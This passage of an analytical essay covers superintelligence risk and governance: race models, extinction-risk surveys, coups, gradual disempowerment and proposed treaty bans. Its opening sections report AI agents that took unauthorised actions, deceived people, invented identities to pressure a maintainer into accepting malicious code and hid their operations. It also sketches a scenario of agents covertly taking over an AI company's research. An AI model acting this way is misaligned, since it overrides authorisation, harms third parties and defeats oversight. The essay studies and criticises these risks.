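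This does not show that the agents wanted lasting power over people. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In Thorstad's terms, the incident is good evidence that AI agents will pursue useful means that nobody authorised, and much weaker evidence that they would do so to a catastrophic degree. The inquiry could not settle that question because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied on often-unreliable AI agents to read much of the material, and agreed not to examine whether the agents in the incident would have done worse things under other conditions.

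Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating developers had reported six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thinks another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then bring later models into it and gradually take over the company's research. She expects frontier agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

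Cotra's percentage expresses an impression and isn't based on a measured scale. A group of agents trying to pass a test might stop once it has passed, but her scenario requires aims that outlast any task. A commenter on her essay suggests that the agents were trying very hard to finish their work, and that communication and concealment helped them do it. That is probably a better description, but it is only mildly reassuring because instrumental convergence is supposed to work the same way.

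A smaller incident occurred later in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting it. That person refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

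AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off some safety filters and not told them to avoid deceiving people. Some tasks were also misconfigured, so that agents thought they had no legitimate solution. The 10 runs out of 122 therefore do not show how often agents would act this way in ordinary use. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the difference between 17 and two is a poor way to compare the models. Task difficulty does not fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted this way when they had what they needed to succeed. AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their targets were real.

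In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without asking permission. Internal testing caught these problems, but they show that alignment can get worse from one version to the next. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing it from giving up too easily. Customers want an agent that keeps going when it meets an obstacle, but some obstacles are restrictions it should respect.

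Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, rate the risk of catastrophe as low, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, while OpenAI was pausing some of its work, Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Yet Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. This disclosure is compatible with the low rating, as a model may break rules fairly often and still be unable to cause a catastrophe because people can detect it and shut it down. But the rating would apply only to models with roughly the same abilities, so it would be a poor guide to superintelligence.

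The incidents show that present training methods can produce agents that knowingly break rules to reach a goal. A superintelligence with this tendency would be very dangerous. Developers may prevent this, since they now know about the problem and have strong reasons to fix it. But it will be hard to tell whether they have succeeded, because a year without incidents could mean that agents had become more obedient or better at hiding what they do.

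### Expert estimates of extinction risk

The most widely used estimates come from the AI Impacts survey of 2023, which put several versions of the question to AI researchers.

| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance of the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
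| Chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that the long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. Scher and colleagues cite the survey's finding that 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. With other wordings of the question, the share was as high as 51%. So when about half of respondents in the next round gave at least a 10% chance, that was not clear evidence that researchers had become more worried.

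The answers are also inconsistent. The median estimate for extinction caused by a loss of control was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in general, even though the general case includes the specific one and must be at least as likely. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double the median, the survey measures general concern more than precise beliefs about probability.

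Experts in AI may not be good at this kind of forecasting. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, gave 0.38%. Neither group has a record of predicting events like this, since there are no past cases of human extinction to check forecasts against.

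Individual estimates are even harder to compare. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which need not mean extinction. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dismisses warnings of extinction as "doomsday narratives", according to CBS News. Anthropic sells AI and Nvidia sells the chips it runs on, so both men have a financial interest in how the public sees the danger.

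Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because societies take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly, such as those in the nuclear industry. The argument would still hold if the true figure were 1%, because that is many times higher than the risks regulators already treat as serious.

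## Why the transition is a problem of governance

A developer that thought its next system had a 1% chance of causing extinction could stop work on it, but its rivals could carry on. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra did not bind any other company. The outcome of the transition therefore depends on engineering and on many separate decisions by companies and states. The usual ways of managing a dangerous technology may work badly.

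### Why ordinary safeguards may not be enough

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, and courts award damages after harm has occurred. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that full compensation is impossible when the victim is dead or the culprit cannot pay. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive damages.

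Most AI failures are not like this. People stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, and investigators learned much from it. Trial and error will probably keep working for systems that people can switch off, but it could fail with the first system they cannot, if earlier incidents were a poor guide to its behaviour. A long run without disaster can also mislead people. Rendall and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, where states behave as if deterrence will always work because it has not failed yet.

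The builders of superintelligence would collect much of the profit, while everyone on Earth would share the risk. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but is exposed to the danger anyway. A company with 5,000 employees accounts for less than a millionth of the people an extinction would kill. The risk is usually compared to pollution, but a factory owner can live away from the smoke, whereas the builders of superintelligence could not escape an extinction. They therefore have a strong personal reason to be careful, though that reason weakens if they expect a less careful rival to build the system anyway. Some benefits would also reach outsiders, and a patient whose disease a superintelligence could cure would be harmed by delay. Shared risk is therefore a good reason to give outsiders a say, but they might not ask for slower progress.

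Institutions may also be too slow for rapid AI progress, especially where a danger grows faster than the defence against it. Chan and colleagues contrast cyberspace, where attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, with biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

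Governments can move quickly in an emergency. In March 2020, many legislatures passed emergency laws within days, but they were responding to a danger that everyone could see and had existing public health laws to build on. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

AI companies hold much of that evidence. To judge whether AI research is about to accelerate, an outsider would need to know how a developer divides its research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or do not specify which figures to report. Some companies publish figures voluntarily, but they choose which ones and can stop at any time. The lack of disclosure is probably the easiest problem to fix, because legislators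 could require disclosure even if they disagreed about the size of the risk.

### A race in which safety costs speed

Suppose several teams all want a safe superintelligence, but each wants to build it first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety the teams would give up.

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so only the winner's precautions matter. Capability decides the race when µ is high, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions when µ is low.

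A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all teams choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so the cut brings a gain of εse/µ. The cut also has a cost of ε/n, because the team wins one time in n and then runs an extra risk ε of disaster. No team gains by changing its safety level alone when the gain equals the cost, which gives

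s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives a number above 1, teams choose complete safety.

With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level s of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of those cases, for an expected payoff of 0.25. If both teams chose complete safety, each team's payoff would double to 0.5. But if only one team did so, it would win only one race in eight, and its payoff would fall to 0.125. Both teams would therefore prefer that both choose complete safety, but neither can bring that about without an agreement.

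Knowledge changes the result. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety to make up for their weakness. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by e, so a close race is a dangerous one. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
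|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and at this value of µ more teams increase it. Raising µ also reduces the risk. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the three risks fall to 0%, 33% and 42%. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team then seldom wins. With µ = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Both risks are small, so this exception is not very reassuring.

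The model's most surprising result is that the danger is lowest when rivals know nothing about one another. The disclosure that Chan and colleagues recommend could still be compatible with this result if a regulator receives the figures in confidence. Armstrong and colleagues also accept that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement.

The percentages are not forecasts. The model has a single race with one winner, and it leaves out customers, courts and reputations, all of which can make an unsafe product unprofitable. It is also too optimistic in assuming that any team can have complete safety by choosing it, whereas real developers may not know how to achieve it even if they put safety first. But these details do not change the main mechanism, which is that people who dislike risk may still take a great deal of it if they care enough about who wins.

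### The unilateralist's curse

A group can take too much risk even when all its members want only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Members judge the action's value independently and make honest mistakes. The action goes ahead if even one member overestimates its value enough, so the most optimistic member decides for all. In 1859, for example, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released a few, thinking they would do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

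Suppose releasing an AI system would have a value of −1 on some scale, and each developer's estimate of that value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would mistakenly think the release worthwhile about 16% of the time. If N developers could each release the system, and each has probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. That is about 50% for four developers, 58% for five and 82% for ten, even though none of them is biased or selfish.

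Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects working on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Only the few that could build a leading system matter here. Developers also read the same research and hire from the same universities, so their errors are not independent. This weakens the unilateralist's curse but makes it more likely that all of them will be wrong together.

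Developers could share their evidence before acting, and they could require a higher estimated value when others are also able to act. In one example from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, the best rule for two agents is to act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and for four agents the threshold rises to 1. Such a rule works only if everyone follows it, and a developer who mainly wants to win has little reason to do so.

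The same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block an action, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council can with their vetoes. If a treaty needs every signatory to ratify it, the most pessimistic government decides whether it takes effect, so the group will act too rarely. Requiring unanimous consent to build superintelligence would therefore replace a bias toward action with a bias toward inaction, although too much caution is easier to correct than extinction.

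An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who defied the majority have often done great good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false. It also quotes Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conceding that conformity might not have been a net benefit in the past. Many forces already discourage dissent, so the curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level.

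This is a good argument against a general rule of conformity. But hospitals could have abandoned handwashing if Semmelweis had been wrong, and Petrov's independent judgement made an irreversible act less likely. The examples support tolerating dissenters whose mistakes other people can undo, but give little reason to let any one developer risk extinction on everyone's behalf.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

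States, like companies, can race to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would create three risks: being overtaken by the rival, starting a war, and losing control of the technology.

At most one side can win, and it may not be the side that started the race. A government that races because it fears a competitor may turn a cautious country into the competitor it feared. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public behaviour does not suggest an attempt to beat the United States to superintelligence. The United States has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Public behaviour is limited evidence, because a secret programme would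 be hard to see from outside, but it weakens the claim that the United States must race because China already is.

War could come from miscalculation, because governments cannot count an AI model's abilities the way they count missiles, and both sides might expect to win. Governments might also hand military decisions to machines to save time in a crisis. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating part of a nuclear launch. Some states have attacked because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that superintelligence would easily provoke such an attack, since leaders may dismiss it as science fiction and both sides have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced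 chips and its status is already in dispute.

Loss of control has no precedent in earlier arms races. Racing leaves less time for alignment research and draws money and people away from it. It also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety and for the public to debate the risks. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind, and compare this with the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red". In the race model, officials would make this choice even without extreme enmity. If a rival would otherwise win with a safe system, officials would accept a 20% risk of disaster at any enmity above 0.2.

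Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that the United States should build a large lead and use part of it to work on safety. The race model partly supports this, because when capabilities are public, a leader that is far ahead can take full precautions. But nobody can count on such a lead, and trying to gain one may make others hurry. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan requires China not to attack first and the American government to care about alignment, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They would rather have states share safety research, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did this with nuclear weapons when it told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent their unauthorised use.

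### How a technically successful transition could still fail people

Even if superintelligent systems do exactly what their owners ask, the owners might ask for help in seizing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways they could do this. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with obedient AI systems and use them to seize power or to keep it. Someone inside an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems, which would remain when a government or an army adopted them. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than any opponent.

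Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on power work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others". Persuading a few key decision-makers might be enough to disable a court or legislature.

One defence is to require AI systems to follow the law, whoever gives the orders. Chan and colleagues suggest this for governments, and also want them to share key information about their AI systems with the public. These measures would help more against an open abuse of power than against a secret loyalty, which whoever built it in would leave out of any published document. Outsiders would need a reliable way to test for secret loyalties.

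People could also lose power without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to attend to what people want.

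A state could come to tax automated companies, defend itself with automated forces and run its offices with software. Even if every replacement saved money and every AI system did its job as instructed, citizens could no longer pressure the government by striking or refusing to serve, though they could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses of influence in one area could speed up losses in others. For example, companies with few human workers might use their wealth to win political rules that suit them. Competition would make the process hard to stop, because a firm or country that kept people in charge might fall behind.

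Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work, yet many countries treat them well and politicians seek their votes. People could similarly live on income from AI companies if they owned shares or had a legal right to part of the profits. But pensioners live among working relatives and fellow citizens who expect to grow old themselves, and the officials who pay their pensions are human. These protections would be weaker if nearly everyone were in the pensioners' position. Gradual disempowerment is therefore plausible but not inevitable, and much depends on whether people secure ownership and political rights while institutions still need people.

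### Would competition protect people better than central rules?

Some critics think central control of AI is the greater danger. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, warn that confining it to a few developers would concentrate power and create single points of failure. On this view, it is safer for many companies and countries to have capable systems that can check one another.

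There are good reasons to have many AI developers rather than a single authority. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power, and that progress in fields where defence is easier than attack could make the world more stable. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down research at every company except its favourite. If one of many competitors makes a mistake, the others may still be able to respond, whereas a mistake by a single authority can be catastrophic.

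But the protection depends on rivals being nearly equal. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that openly available models lag the best closed ones by about four months, which is a modest gap at today's pace. If progress became ten times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, and the leader might be able to act before anyone caught up.

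Competition also works poorly where attack is easier than defence. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn consider the possibility that superintelligence leads to a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. If thousands of groups could build it, one of them could use it even if almost all the others had good intentions. Competition would not remedy gradual disempowerment either, because it is one of the forces that would drive people out of their roles.

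The spread of AI protects better against a coup than against an engineered pandemic or a system that escapes control. People who disagree about central rules often disagree about which of these dangers is most likely. As a middle course, many AI developers could compete under common safety rules, like airlines, if governments were able to enforce those rules abroad as well as at home.

### Criteria for judging proposals

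Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn offer a list of criteria for plans to govern the transition. They do not argue for a particular political theory. They ask instead how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those were to begin with. Their twelve criteria fall under four headings:

| Heading | What a good plan would do |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reach safe superintelligence and spread its benefits soon; ensure that developers have good safety methods and use them; be able to stabilise the world if a failure to cooperate would otherwise be catastrophic; avoid chaos and conflict |
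| Allocation | Give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the benefits; satisfy a wide range of values once this costs only a tiny part of total resources; avoid needless concentration or upheaval of wealth and power |
| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds that can suffer; coordinate the creation of new minds |
| Process | Decide with wisdom and technical understanding; act quickly, or slow development enough for slower decisions to work; adapt laws and norms to new conditions |

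The allocation criteria rest partly on how much the economy could grow. Paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would take far more than today's world output. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, about six doublings, the same payments would take only 5% of output. Someone who opposes a basic income now because it costs too much might support one then. Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence or where, so most people also have a selfish reason to agree in advance to share the gains, for the same reason they buy insurance.

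The population criteria are less familiar. If AI systems had experiences that mattered morally, a company could mistreat enormous numbers of them without anyone noticing. Digital minds with equal votes could also upset democracy, because one could copy itself until its copies outnumbered human voters. A society would then have to deny votes to some persons, limit the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

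The criteria can conflict. A power strong enough to stop any dangerous project might also be strong enough to take over the world, so a plan that does well on stability could do badly on the distribution of power. Speed can also conflict with safety. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn do not rank their criteria, and they note that the value of fast progress depends on how much people care about living to benefit from it. Two people could accept the whole list and still disagree about a ten-year delay if one was seriously ill and the other was thinking mainly of future generations.

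## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Governments could ban the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The best-known call for such a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from powerful technology (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be built safely and kept controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Both conditions must be met, so the ban would continue if scientists were satisfied but most people still objected.

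The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists signatories who agree on little else. They include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and five Nobel laureates. More than 71,000 people have now signed. Russell says the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. As he describes it, the proposal resembles drug approval, except that a drug regulator has a procedure for deciding when the evidence is good enough. The Statement does not specify who would judge the scientific consensus, which country's public has to agree, or who would enforce the ban.

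The Future of Life Institute also polled 2,000 American adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI before proving it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but nearly a third of respondents gave neither the 64% nor the 5% answer.

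Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll in which 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. Still, 82% of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. These answers are compatible because the proposed ban would have stopped far more than superintelligence. People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, so the 82% probably overstates how firmly voters hold this view.

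### How the MIRI agreement would work

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a fifteen-article draft treaty that would turn such a prohibition into law. They want to halt AI progress before anyone creates an AGI that could automate AI research. Models improve because developers use more compute and find better algorithms, so the treaty would restrict both.

It would measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs during a training run. The limits are as follows:

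- Above 10^24 FLOP, training a model would be illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without asking.
- Developers could add at most 10^23 FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the treaty.

The upper limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used about three times as much training compute, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the limit low to leave room for error and for better algorithms.

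A developer seeking approval would have to submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and consent in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could exempt work it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Chip factories could stay open if inspectors could follow each new AI chip from production to installation. The two governments could also cap annual production, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the treaty and build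 superintelligence before others reacted.

The research rules would forbid work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also forbid methods for training across scattered small clusters and the design of more efficient AI chips. Teaching or publishing prohibited research would also be illegal. Governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, although around 70,000 people attend the leading conferences.

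A member that suspected another of cheating could demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection. Violators could face closer monitoring, loss of hardware, and sanctions, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, and those countries could face the same sanctions and strikes if they tried to build superintelligence. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to disable or hand over its large clusters.

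Scher and colleagues recognised in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign. They therefore sketched one possible path in six stages:

1. The two heads of state promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governments begin to track chips and study verification.
2. The two countries open secure channels between officials, disclose their most consequential AI systems to each other in confidence every year, and give notice of large training runs.
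3. They negotiate the limits and test ways of checking chip use.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers work on alignment, while governments prepare for problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The first two stages require little of either government and would be useful even without a treaty. But the first three stages wouldn't necessarily slow AI development, and by the fourth, the technology might have advanced past the treaty's limits.

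The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of success, experts agree that their methods work, and a globally monitored project can proceed carefully. They think this might take decades. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but argue that governments should prepare for a long one because they can always end it early. The record of success would have to come from systems weaker than superintelligence, so a decision to go ahead would still assume that the methods work on superintelligence too.

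### Other versions of a ban

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the non-profit ControlAI published in 2024, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years rather than until certain conditions are met. In its first phase, individual countries would pass laws and create institutions strong enough to do this. International institutions would follow in a second phase, to stop rivalry between states or a rogue developer from undoing the national measures.

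National laws are easier to pass than a treaty, but they achieve less on their own. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the gain might be a couple of years.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, wants governments to pursue national bans and an international agreement at the same time. His essay for the magazine Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), calls on the United States to ban superintelligence at home and lead an international agreement, with export controls and sanctions against countries that try to build it. In September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". ControlAI has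 also tried to persuade legislators directly. *The Direct Institutional Plan* mentions draft bills that the organisation wrote for Britain and the United States.

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That is about half the number the MIRI treaty would allow. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient AI techniques. The two plans are otherwise similar, and Scher and colleagues say that the treaty's limit might have to fall to eight.

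By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bans (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The American bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. Unlike the Statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gives it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress.

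### What inspectors could check

Rivals will not stop for long unless each can check that the other has stopped too. Some checks are already possible. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. Miotti gives the example of the Federation of American Scientists, which used free satellite images to track the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them.

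Smaller clusters are harder to find. The table below uses estimates by Scher and colleagues, with an added column for a training run a hundred times larger than the treaty's upper limit.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Can authorities find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
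| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |

The draft treaty is inconsistent about the smallest clusters. Its text gives countries 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared facility, but according to an appendix, authorities will probably need until the second year to register clusters with only 16 chips.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. Inspectors could also read power meters, install cameras and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. For now, most of this requires people on site, because the owner of a chip could probably defeat any remote monitoring built into it.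 Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring inside chips would take two to five years to develop, and they know of little progress since then.

Studies suggest that verifying international AI agreements could become feasible in the long run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods, which draw on security features in chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat all six. But engineers have not yet built or tested much of the equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Ben Harack and colleagues, 2025) finds that states could verify some important agreements if they did the preparatory work first.

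The hardest thing to check is whether someone is using an existing model for dangerous work. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this could wait, because no model seemed capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. That judgement is now out of date, since AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and carries out a growing share of its research. They had warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would need more invasive measures than those in their draft, to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A treaty signed today would probably need such measures from the start.

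### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried once before to put a dangerous new technology under international control at an early stage. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with uranium mining, and inspect all countries. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

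The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying nuclear weapons before agreeing on controls. In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. Soviet scientists tested their own bomb in 1949.

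The Baruch Plan failed partly because it required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its veto while the United States still had the bomb. It also failed because Stalin wanted a bomb and already had people working on one, so fairer terms might not have been enough.

The MIRI treaty avoids some of these problems. The United States and China would put their chips under monitoring at the same time, and neither would keep a superintelligence while the other went without. Each would also have a veto in the treaty's governing council, but this creates a weakness that Baruch was trying to avoid. Inspections of suspected sites need the council's unanimous approval, so at first either country could block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country's intelligence services would keep watching the other, but neither country could legally force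 an inspection.

No treaty text can solve the problem of a government that wants superintelligence. Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower every government, including its own. This argument holds only if leaders believe they could not control superintelligence. Leaders in 1946 knew that an atomic bomb would do what its owner wanted, and many officials today may expect the same of superintelligence. Convincing evidence that they could not control it could therefore do more for a ban than better drafting.

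Miotti is encouraged by later nuclear agreements and points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation may explain this as well as any treaty does. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. India, Pakistan and Israel still acquired weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues think that even one unauthorised superintelligence would be as dangerous as a full nuclear war, so by their standard a ban would have to work much better than the nuclear treaty has.

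### Hidden projects and better algorithms

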